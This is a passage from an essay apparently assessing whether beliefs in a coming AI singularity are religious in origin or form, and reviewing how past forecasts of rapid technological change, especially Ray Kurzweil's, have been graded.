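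The differences are more important. The Rapture rewards people for believing, whereas an intelligence explosion would affect everyone, including people who had never heard of it. God brings about the Rapture and nobody can delay it, but the researchers who asked governments in July 2026 for ways to slow AI development evidently thought people could delay an intelligence explosion. The Rapture is good news for those who expect it, while many people who expect superhuman machines fear them. The blogger Steven Kaas rejected the comparison in his essay "Rapture of the Nerds, Not".

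Some enthusiasts do behave like missionaries, though this is good evidence about them, not about AI. Singularity Utopia wrote for the website Singularity-2045, and a Facebook group of the same name asked members to send "Singularity messages" to friends or strangers by 20:45 on the first day of every month. The group thought greater awareness would bring the Singularity sooner.

### Christian ancestors

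The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that these expectations descend from religion. He thought that modern technology and religion had evolved together, and that religious belief still runs through technical work. According to The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015), Noble's chapter on AI describes a fixation on godlike, disembodied intelligence, which was seen as a step towards personal immortality. Noble saw signs of this fixation in people as different as the logician George Boole, Alan Turing and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

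In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali (2019) notes that Noble and the philosopher John Gray both regard Joachim of Fiore as a lasting influence. Joachim, a twelfth-century Italian abbot, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and expected the third to begin soon. Gray argued in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern utopian movements, including communism, inherited this millenarianism, the belief that the present world will soon end in a total and collective transformation.

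The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn grew up in an evangelical family and attended a Bible college, then lost her faith. Some years later she became absorbed in Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and eventually realized that it offered her the same hopes she had given up. She traced these hopes to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who thought evolution was leading to a final union of minds, which he called the Omega Point. Teilhard's friend, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s.

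Teilhard's ideas closely resemble later ones. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan describes him as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, watching the moon rise over the trenches and reflecting that the Earth would one day be just as dead. He believed intelligence would escape this fate by leaving human flesh behind. He thought technological civilization was already building a planetary brain, and that completing it would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

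But some earlier versions of accelerationist expectations had no such religious purpose. Adams started from coal statistics, and Good from the observation that designing machines is an intellectual task. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which foresaw the rise of the machines. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines, reasoning that if animals could evolve from much simpler things, machines might too.

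### Löwith against Blumenberg

Historians of ideas had a similar debate about progress in general. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern idea of progress is Christian eschatology (doctrine about the end of the world) with God removed. On his account, modern thinkers who claimed to have broken with religious dogma had taken their central idea from it.

Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964, as Moynihan explains, that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse kept failing to arrive. They gradually stopped assuming that God had arranged all of history in advance, and began to see it as something they made themselves through discoveries and inventions. But Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer to the question of what history is for. When Christian answers lost their hold, people looked for one in the idea of progress, and exaggerated that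 idea in the attempt.

Blumenberg's account is more useful here because it separates a reasonable idea from the larger questions people expect it to answer. People can notice that software is getting more efficient, or ask whether AI could speed up research, without drawing on Christianity. But Kurzweil's prediction that the universe will "wake up" once machines have turned its matter into computers gives the universe a purpose, and no trend in the price of computing could show that it has one.

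Moynihan applies the same distinction to AI. He is suspicious of the hope that a superintelligence with the right values would solve every problem and bring history to a perfect close, a hope that resembles belief in the Christian millennium. However, he takes the danger of extinction seriously, and argued in a 2020 book that the idea of human extinction is distinctly modern. It differs from the idea of an apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, because extinction ends morality while the universe carries on. He now admits that religious habits of thought can still distort discussions of extinction, and may have distorted his book's conclusion.

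Moynihan also finds medieval parallels. Theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God actually does from everything an all-powerful God could do, and some found the second category frightening. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between AI that shares human values and AI that does not. The resemblance is real, but AI researchers needn't have borrowed the idea from theologians, since anyone who imagines a being far more powerful than people will soon wonder what would restrain it.

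### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who later named this kind of theory the big bang, disliked it partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported microwave radiation coming from every direction in the sky, much as the theory implied. Most cosmologists accepted the theory on this evidence, which did not depend on Lemaître's religion.

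The origins of a belief do matter if nothing else supports it. If someone expects machines to resurrect the dead only because the idea has always appealed to people, then learning why it appeals removes that reason. The computing data are unaffected, because Kurzweil's prices for old calculators would be the same even if religious ideas had never influenced him.

### Geraci's four features

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci makes a charge about structure. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. In those texts God is about to defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. He will then establish a new kingdom, where the saved will live for ever in glorified bodies. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial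 Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, list four matching features of what Geraci calls Apocalyptic AI:

1. **Dualism.** The world divides into mind and body, and likewise into machine and biology, or software and hardware.
2. **Alienation.** People suffer because biological minds learn slowly and then die.
3. **A new world.** Intelligent machines will overcome this in a glorious world of computation.
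4. **Transformed people.** Human beings will join that world by uploading their minds into machines.

Geraci also stresses that the change is supposed to be inevitable. The table applies these tests to Kurzweil, to an estimate by Tom Davidson, and to "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which the investor Marc Andreessen published in 2023. Davidson estimated, before the current arguments over bottlenecks, that sufficiently advanced AI would give a 30 per cent chance of explosive growth this century.

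| Feature | Kurzweil | Davidson's estimate | Andreessen's manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism | In part | No | No |
| Alienation | Yes | No | Complains of stagnation, not mortality |
| A new world | Yes | Much faster growth, perhaps | Growth without end |
| Transformed people | Yes | No | No |
| Inevitable | Yes | No | No, since opponents could slow it down |

Kurzweil fits this pattern well. He complains about the brain's "extremely slow connections", expects people to live as long as they want, and thinks the whole process follows a law. He also expects two stages, with machines first reaching the human level in 2029 and people merging with them by 2045. Geraci finds the same two-stage structure in Christian history, where Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God creates the New Jerusalem.

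Kurzweil's dualism is only partly religious, though. In an interview quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says that "a person is a mind file" and laments that people have no backup. But he thinks of a mind as a pattern in physical matter, a view that many philosophers hold without any interest in an afterlife. Unlike a Christian soul, which can exist without a body, a program needs hardware to run. Kurzweil's view also has no last judgement that separates the righteous from the wicked, an element that Geraci's four features leave out.

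Davidson's estimate has little in common with apocalyptic prophecy, because it gives a 70 per cent chance that the predicted change will not happen, whereas a prophet presents the coming kingdom as certain. Geraci's features therefore describe a particular set of books, and critics are wrong to apply them to everyone who expects fast change.

### Andreessen's creed

The manifesto sounds more religious than anything by Kurzweil. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion writing in The Immanent Frame, points out its "creedal note". Andreessen begins sentence after sentence with "We believe", and "We believe in evolution" appears twice. He also lists patron saints and enemies.

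Yet Andreessen says that he and his allies are not utopians, and he expects markets and innovation to spiral upwards for ever. An apocalypse ends history, so endless growth is close to the opposite. He has written a creed, but it lacks the apocalyptic content Geraci describes. Even a plain table of growth forecasts could contain that content. Political parties also declare shared beliefs in this style. The style suits Andreessen, who mainly wants to persuade people to build technology faster. A reader's dislike of his tone is not evidence about next year's growth rate.

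### Robots in Japan, and whose apocalypse it is

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religion shapes what people expect of machines. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, holds that natural and man-made objects can have spiritual power. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers offered flowers. In 1928, Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some visitors prayed to it. Robots could have a place in sacred life without human minds being uploaded into them.

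This supports the claim that culture shapes how people imagine advanced AI. Someone from a Christian culture may picture a saviour or destroyer, while someone from another culture pictures a companion. It is much weaker evidence that culture shapes when people expect advanced AI to arrive. The Japanese investor Masayoshi Son has predicted superintelligence within a decade as confidently as anyone in California, although he studied there.

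Ali also thinks Geraci's account is too narrow because it leaves out race. He observes that the people who write about apocalyptic AI are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and that Joachim identified the Muslim leader Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. He suggests that warnings about existential risk may serve, perhaps only rhetorically, to preserve white dominance when others are contesting it. Since these writers come from such a narrow group, there is good reason to ask whose future they have in mind, but the claim about dominance needs evidence of the warnings' effects. Neither point is evidence about how quickly AI will improve.

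### Pascal on a web forum

One episode comes closer to religious practice than anything in Geraci's list. In 2010 a member of the forum LessWrong imagined a future superintelligence that would punish people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler describes the uproar and anxiety that followed, compares the thought experiment with older religious arguments, and treats expectations of this kind as "implicit religion".

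In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would gain everything if he existed and lose little if he did not. The argument works for any probability above zero, so it cannot help anyone decide what the probability is. Similarly, the enormous stakes of AI may be a good reason to prepare for rapid change even if it is unlikely, but they are not evidence for a forecast that it will happen.

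### Immortality, money and importance

The most personal part of the critique concerns motives. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, opens *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), with Ray Kurzweil's plan to bring back his father, Fredric, who died in 1970, when Ray was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He hopes that an AI will combine them with DNA from the grave and memories from living people's brains to produce someone he can talk to. According to Becker, Kurzweil himself says this loss first interested him in near-future technology.

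Horgan (2025), in *The Singularity Cult*, also considers the singularity movement's money and power. He compares today's AI billionaires with the robber barons, but says they want longer lives as well as more wealth. In 2008 he spoke as the token sceptic at a conference on the singularity, and he says he then thought of its followers as people "too smart to worship God". ChatGPT surprised him, and he now takes the movement seriously, mainly because rich and politically connected people have joined it.

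The philosopher Émile Torres attributes these expectations to atheists seeking the meaning that religion used to provide. In an influential 2024 essay, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the ideologies behind AI development to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* compared belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at almost everything, to a conspiracy theory. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God".

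Van Geuns finds the link with eugenics less damaging than Gebru and Torres do. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, and its influence spread so widely that many other ideas are connected with it too. Francis Galton, who coined the word, also pioneered the statistical method of regression, which economists now use to estimate whether AI raises productivity. She notes, however, that Galton openly wanted eugenics to become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". The comparison of a scientific programme to a religion can therefore come from its supporters as well as its critics.

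People inside the industry describe their motives differently. An essay in The Free Press reports that "building God" is a running joke at parties in the San Francisco area, and that nobody means it literally. It says most AI researchers are materialists who find meaning in absorbing work, as people always have. This account is believable, but people are poor judges of their own motives.

The wish for immortality cannot explain why everyone who expects rapid change does so, since Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill people. A wish for importance is harder to rule out, because warning that the world may end can make someone feel as important as promising paradise does.

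### How much to discount an interested witness

A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has bad reasons for making it. But outsiders often have to rely on what insiders tell them, and in those cases the insiders' motives matter.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy within ten years. She asks an independent expert, who would predict it 90 per cent of the time if it were going to happen and 30 per cent if it were not. If the expert predicts it, she should raise her estimate to about 43 per cent. Suppose she instead asks a company founder, who would predict it 95 per cent of the time if it were going to happen and 80 per cent if it were not. If he predicts it, she should raise her estimate only to about 23 per cent.

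The founder's testimony is almost no evidence for the forecast, but it isn't evidence against it either. A critic who lowers his estimate because the founder stands to profit makes the opposite mistake from someone who simply believes the founder. Testimony against a speaker's interest deserves more weight, so an AI executive who said that progress had stalled would be worth listening to.

Sceptics have interests too. Mensch's company competes with richer ones that promise AGI to investors. Horgan became well known for *The End of Science* (1996), which argued that the greatest scientific discoveries had already been made, and an AI that revolutionized physics would embarrass him. These interests don't make either man wrong. People who worry about such interests can look for predictions on which forecasters stand to lose something, as MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen do in their $60,000 bet against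 Moll and Ho.

One of Becker's points about motives does bear on the forecast. Kurzweil writes that people *will* fill the universe with intelligence, as if technology's course were fixed. Becker argues that this language is convenient for developers because it implies that nobody is responsible for that course. It is also inaccurate. Moore's law continued because executives kept deciding to spend money on it, and they could have decided otherwise. Anyone who extends such a trend is therefore predicting that people will keep making the same choice.

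### Faith without evidence

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, attack the evidence directly. Bringsjord and Bringsjord, in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, begin from the New Testament's description of faith as being sure of what one hopes for and certain of what one does not see. Fideism is the view that people should hold such a belief without evidence, or even against it. Their argument has five steps:

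1. Some claims are both weighty and unseen: they imply that something momentous exists or will happen, but nobody can observe it yet.
2. A belief in such a claim must rest on deductive argument, on direct perception, or on faith.
3. The claim that a singularity will occur within about a century is weighty and unseen.
4. The abstract arguments for it fail, and what people can perceive counts against it. A sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse.
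5. So people who believe in the singularity do so on faith, which may be acceptable in religion but not in science or engineering.

The second step leaves little room for ordinary forecasting. In January 2020, an epidemiologist with a few weeks of case counts could expect a pandemic, a momentous event that nobody could see yet, without having a deductive proof. Such a forecast rests on probable reasoning from past data, which can be good or bad without being faith. The Bringsjords' moderate form of rationalism, however, accepts an "evident" argument instead of a proof. If that includes arguments from data, the dispute is about how good the data are.

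The fourth step has become less plausible. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people held short text conversations with a human and a language model at the same time, then had to say which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, people chose it over the real human 73 per cent of the time, a result no toddler could match. The Bringsjords counted the toddler's superiority as evidence against a singularity, so by their own standard the loss of that superiority must make a singularity at least somewhat more likely.

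A machine could master conversation without being able to design its successor, so success at conversation doesn't make a singularity probable. Children also still learn language from far less data than machines do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by the age of thirteen, whereas developers train language models on trillions. But a critic who now changes the test from conversation to efficient learning should say in advance what would count as success.

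### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that being a "Singularitarian" is "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". He said he had not been looking for a replacement for religion. He had begun to study technological trends to time his inventions, since a product designed for this year's components may be out of date by the time it reaches the shops.

This is a good answer for computing, where he collected real data and the trend was real, but a poor one for many of the things he attaches to the trend. Nobody knows how to read memories out of a living brain, so better chips don't bring him closer to recreating his father. In 2023 he described a chatbot based on his father's writings. When he asked it the meaning of life, it replied, "Love." Becker thinks its answers look like those of any generic chatbot.

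One person can therefore believe some parts of a forecast because of evidence and others out of hope. The evidence gets weaker as the claims get larger. There is a great deal of evidence for rapid improvement in AI, only uncertain estimates for a self-sustaining intelligence explosion, and no evidence for the awakening of the universe. Critics who call all of these expectations faith and enthusiasts who call them all science are both partly wrong.

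Singularity Utopia's defence has that second fault. The blogger insists that the singularity rests "wholly on logic and rationality" because it involves human powers and nothing supernatural. But a prediction can avoid the supernatural and still lack evidence, as would a prediction that every garage will have a flying car by Christmas.

### Faith in human uniqueness

Proponents sometimes reply that sceptics are the ones relying on faith, because they assume that no machine could ever do what a human mind does. Turing answered two objections of this sort in 1950. The first was that God had given thinking souls to people and not to machines. Turing replied that this would restrict God's power to give a soul to a machine if he wished. The second was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that they were impossible. Turing thought people who raised this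 objection needed consolation more than refutation.

The countercharge is fair against someone who says that machines can never think and gives no reason. The Bringsjords apply their test only to claims that something momentous exists or will happen, so a confident denial needs no evidence. That is too lenient, because the claim that people will remain the cleverest things on Earth for another century is also a forecast.

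But few of the sceptics with the most important arguments here rely on human uniqueness. Moll and Imas accept that AI's capabilities are exploding and doubt only that economic growth will do the same. Thorstad's case depends on diminishing returns, which would apply to machines as much as to people. Becker does argue that brains are very unlike computers, but he cites the chemistry of synapses and the role of the body. Neuroscientists can check these claims, and he would have to give them up if a machine without a body did everything a person does.

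### Believers who welcome the comparison

Some religious people think the critics have noticed something true but drawn the wrong conclusion. Lincoln Cannon (2011), a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, agrees in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* that the singularity is not itself a religion, but considers it compatible with religious views, including his own. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*, Cannon (2014) treats Kurzweil's success as evidence that religion is evolving, not dying. He observes that Kurzweil was already a successful inventor but became an influential futurist only after he began to use religious language, as in the title *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

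Kurzweil has encouraged this reading. Geraci cites passages where Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest" and refers to the need for a new religion. Geraci thinks commentators who overlook these passages miss Kurzweil's honesty. The engineer Anthony Levandowski took the idea more literally and founded a church, Way of the Future, devoted to a godhead based on AI.

Someone can agree that these expectations are religious without accepting any particular date for the transformation. Teilhard, for example, could have been right about the direction of evolution but wrong by a million years about its speed. Cannon and Horgan both treat the resemblance to religion as if it were evidence, Cannon as a reason to take the singularity seriously and Horgan as a reason to distrust it.

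### Which charges count against the forecast?

Only the charge about evidence bears directly on whether rapid change is coming, and critics have to make it separately for each claim. Motives matter when outsiders must take someone's word. They matter most for the question of whether AI is speeding up its own development, because Anthropic and OpenAI supply most of the figures and would profit from impressive ones. They matter much less for transistor counts or national productivity statistics, which other people can check.

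The religious origins and form of these expectations are mainly evidence about how people hold them. A forecaster raised on stories of a promised end might be too certain, too attached to a single date, or too ready to assume that everything will change at once. Those are reasons to check the work, but a forecaster can correct all of them without giving up the forecast. If Kurzweil removed every mention of immortality from his books, tests could still confirm or refute his prediction that machines will match people by 2029.

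## How have past predictions of rapid change turned out?

People who expect rapid change often point to the record of earlier forecasts, above all Kurzweil's. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, has credited him with a "stunning 86% accuracy rate". In *Futurist Predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the list of predictions Diamandis had cited and calculated an accuracy rate of 7 per cent.

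The two figures differ so much partly because they cover different lists of predictions. Diamandis repeated the score Kurzweil gave himself for 147 predictions about 2009, while Luu graded a list from Wikipedia. But even people who grade the same predictions can reach very different totals.

### What counts as a hit

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code he meant. By September, AI was writing nowhere near that share of code for programmers in general. At Anthropic the answer is less clear, since the company's own figure for May 2026 was "more than 80 per cent".

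John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, gives an older example in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to build into clothing and surroundings. This was literally false. It could be read loosely as a claim that phones would do the work of computers, but people could already buy such phones in 2005, since the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had come out in 2002.

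The total also depends on how a grader divides up the text. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, and graders have counted 108, 147 or 172 predictions in that description. A volunteer who helped grade the book for *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) pointed to a passage that predicted intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads would still be conventional. The passage fails if graded as a single prediction but scores 50 per cent if graded as two, because local roads did stay conventional.

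A hit rate also doesn't show how hard the predictions were. Luu gives Bryan Caplan a score of 100 per cent, and explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's extravagant claims. Anyone can build a good record by predicting that next year will resemble this one, but that prediction will fail in a year of major change.

### Kurzweil's marks for 2009

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) judged 115 of his 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the total, but by "essentially correct" he meant that he expected the predictions to come true within a year or two, so those 12 had not yet come true when he published the score.

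Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted graders with less at stake. *Assessing Kurzweil: The Gory Details* explains that he divided the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered and nine did the work. Each went through the statements in a different random order, so nobody could choose the easy ones. Together they made 531 judgements.

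Some of his rules favoured Kurzweil. A statement counted as true if it came true by the end of 2011, two years late, and there was no penalty for predicting the obvious. Other rules were strict. Volunteers gave no benefit of the doubt to ambiguous wording, and asked whether a reader in 1999 could have used the prediction.

A second group of volunteers, on the website Youtopia, graded the same statements but could pick which to judge and see one another's answers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports those results. The volunteers' figures below are shares of all their judgements.

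| Graders | Year predicted | True or weakly true | In between or undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Armstrong thinks 42 per cent is impressive for such specific predictions, since a detailed statement about the future can be false in many more ways than it can be true. He is less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions, which counts nearly all of them as successes and so gives Kurzweil no reason to change his method.

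### Who dictates their email?

In one disputed prediction, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, though they would still use keyboards, and that the software would be far more accurate than human transcribers. He marked this "partially correct", citing a dictation app that had become one of the most popular free iPhone programs in December 2009, but admitted that dictation did not account for most text.

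Armstrong marked the same prediction false. Nearly everyone he knew of still typed, and tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found that software made many more mistakes than human transcribers. So he and Kurzweil hardly disagreed about what had happened. Kurzweil gave credit for a technology that had arrived and was spreading, while Armstrong asked whether the prediction was true as written, and only the part about keyboards clearly was.

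Kurzweil's 86 per cent excludes partial credit of this kind, but he interprets some of the predictions it includes just as generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he counted the printer on the desk to get close to a dozen.

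Some of the gap may be the volunteers' fault, since a person who has never heard of a niche product will mark a prediction false when Kurzweil knows of a company that sells it. That can't explain much of the gap, though, because Kurzweil usually predicted that these things would be common, and well-informed volunteers would have heard of a common product.

### Screens, chips and virtual sex

The 2019 predictions show more clearly where Kurzweil's method fails. Armstrong later published *Kurzweil's Predictions' Individual Scores*, a table of the average mark for each statement. Every volunteer marked the same five statements false, all about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and a virtual sense of touch so convincing that people would often prefer it for sex even when their partner was nearby.

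His prediction about privacy did much better. In 1999 he wrote that by 2019 people would protect themselves with nearly unbreakable encryption, but a database somewhere would still record practically every move they made. The volunteers gave it one of the best ratings on the list.

In a 2020 comment on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a reader noted that the forecasts about software had been more accurate than those about hardware and biology. Carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon, but neural networks were in wide use, and phones could translate speech in ordinary conversation. Several of these forecasts had come true only in the previous few years, so a grader in 2015 would have marked them wrong.

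A prediction can also look right by luck, depending on when it is graded. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would happen remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true for a time in 2020 because of the pandemic, which had nothing to do with accelerating technology.

Timing matters in judging Kurzweil's predictions because he studied trends in order to time his inventions. His defenders sometimes say that he is right about what will happen and only a little early, which might be good enough for a historian. But a business opened in 1999 that depended on automatic translation of phone calls in 2009 would have gone bankrupt before the technology was ready.

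### Three years to 2029

The deadline for Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, has not yet passed. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 that it would come true. The bet requires a much harder test than the one GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. Each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, and the computer has to fool at least two of three judges.

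In Kurzweil's film, an AI character fails this test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He argues that such an outcome would make his vision essentially correct, because Kapor implied that he was wrong by centuries. This is fair as a comparison of the two men. Kapor would win the bet, but a four-year miss on a forecast made 27 years ahead would still be a very good result.

Kurzweil's date looks much less eccentric than it did. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. By the end of 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first general AI system around 2033. That is still later than Kurzweil's date, and the shift in forecasts does not make him right.

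### Simon's twenty years

Other forecasters were as confident as Kurzweil but much less accurate. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research and later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, about forty years after their prediction. Kurzweil, writing in the 1980s, had expected this to happen by 1998.

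In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could not reliably recognize a face or walk across a cluttered room. These tasks, which people find easy, turned out to be harder to automate than proving theorems in logic, which people find hard. Simon had already seen programs prove such theorems, so it was natural to suppose that the easy tasks would soon follow.

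Simon's mistake shows that expertise doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Few people knew more about AI in 1965, but no computer scientist had yet been able to learn from a failed forecast of human-level AI. Simon extrapolated from about ten years of impressive demonstrations, while Kurzweil based his chess forecast on decades of data on computer speed and on the fact that chess programs got steadily better as computers got faster.

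### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel review the list in 2002, and it judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. In computing and communications the share was about 80 per cent, far higher than in any other field.

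Kahn and Wiener expected pocket telephones and home computers that would communicate with the outside world. They also expected artificial moons to light large areas at night, and thought people would hibernate for months or years, fly on individual platforms, and live permanently under the sea.

Albright attributed the success of the computing forecasts to the steady fall in the cost of electronic components, which made it fairly safe to assume that a room-sized machine would one day fit in a house. No similar trend existed for hibernation. This agrees with the marks for Kurzweil's predictions about software and virtual reality, and with the statistical studies of technology costs, in which a long, measured trend is a useful guide to future costs.

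The 80 per cent is not directly comparable with Kurzweil's 42 per cent. Kahn and Wiener's predictions were often short and loosely worded, and some required only that a technology exist, whereas Kurzweil usually predicted how people would use it. Predicting use is harder because use depends on price, habit and competing products.

### Do the dates fall just before the forecaster dies?

One popular suspicion is that people expect a wonderful technology at the latest date that would still let them benefit from it. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT looked up colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates fell at about the time each colleague would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into the Maes-Garreau law, named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau.

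In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on forecasts of human-level AI. Of 95 forecasts with dates, they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55. Only 12 of those 55 dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would have fallen in that range. Most forecasters were evidently not predicting that AI would arrive just in time to save their lives.

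But Maes had asked about predictions of copying minds, while Armstrong and Sotala studied predictions of machines that think. Someone who hopes to live forever has an obvious reason to want mind copying to arrive within his lifetime, but much less reason to want thinking machines by then. So the law could still hold for forecasts of immortality, and Kurzweil's are suspicious. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, which would let people avoid dying of old age. Luu found that Kurzweil based this on current gains of "almost a half a year" annually, when the American figure was about 0.2 years, and that by 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was then thirteen years away.

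### Is AI always twenty years away?

The second suspicion is that forecasters keep predicting human-level AI about the same number of years ahead, close enough to attract funding but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. In 34 of their 95 forecasts, the predicted date was between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest.

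Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and amateurs gave almost identical forecasts. People still cite this result as proof that expertise is useless for such forecasts. AI Impacts later traced the result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The mistake was in how they sorted the forecasters, so it does not affect the total of 34.

In recent surveys, researchers have predicted a progressively shorter wait for machines that outperform people at every task, rather than always placing them the same number of years away. The median forecast was 45 years in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 38 years in a 2022 survey of a similar group, and 24 years in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Between the last two surveys, the median date moved from 2060 to 2047, in the same year that ChatGPT became popular.

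The same surveys asked when every human job would be open to automation. The median answer was 2138 in 2016, 2164 in the next survey, and 2116 in the one after that, so the date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. It is also very hard to reconcile with the 2047 answer. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply in 2047, it is not obvious what people would still be needed for in 2115. Answers that change so much with the wording of the question probably don't come from a worked-out model.

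Metaculus forecasters have changed their minds in both directions as well. In 2020 they thought general AI was about fifty years away, and by early 2025 they thought it was only about five. During 2025 they moved the date about two years later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2028 in April 2025 and was saying "around 2030" by November. He and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again in April 2026.

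Forecasters are right to change their dates when they learn something new, but these shifts show how uncertain any single date is. If new evidence can move the median by ten years within a year or two, a forecast presented as accurate to within a year is too unreliable to plan around.

### Sceptics who were right too soon

In 1965, the year of Simon's twenty-year forecast, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a report comparing AI research to alchemy. He argued that its early successes would not carry over to ordinary human skills. Over the next two decades, this proved much more accurate than Simon's forecast, but Dreyfus was less reliable about particular tasks. He had mocked the chess programs of the day, and in 1967 a chess program beat him.

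Sceptics have often been right that progress is slow but wrong when they named something a machine would not do. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with the game. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though it could do nothing but play chess.

Caplan, who had a perfect betting record, ran into the same problem. In January 2023, just after ChatGPT got a D on one of his economics exams, he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would be getting A's on his exams by 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan usually assumed that dramatic claims were exaggerated, an approach that works well in most fields and had worked for him for years.

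Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid a group of them to predict AI scores on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time got about 7 per cent right. The forecasters expected the top score to reach about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it reached 50 per cent.

### The 2022 tournament

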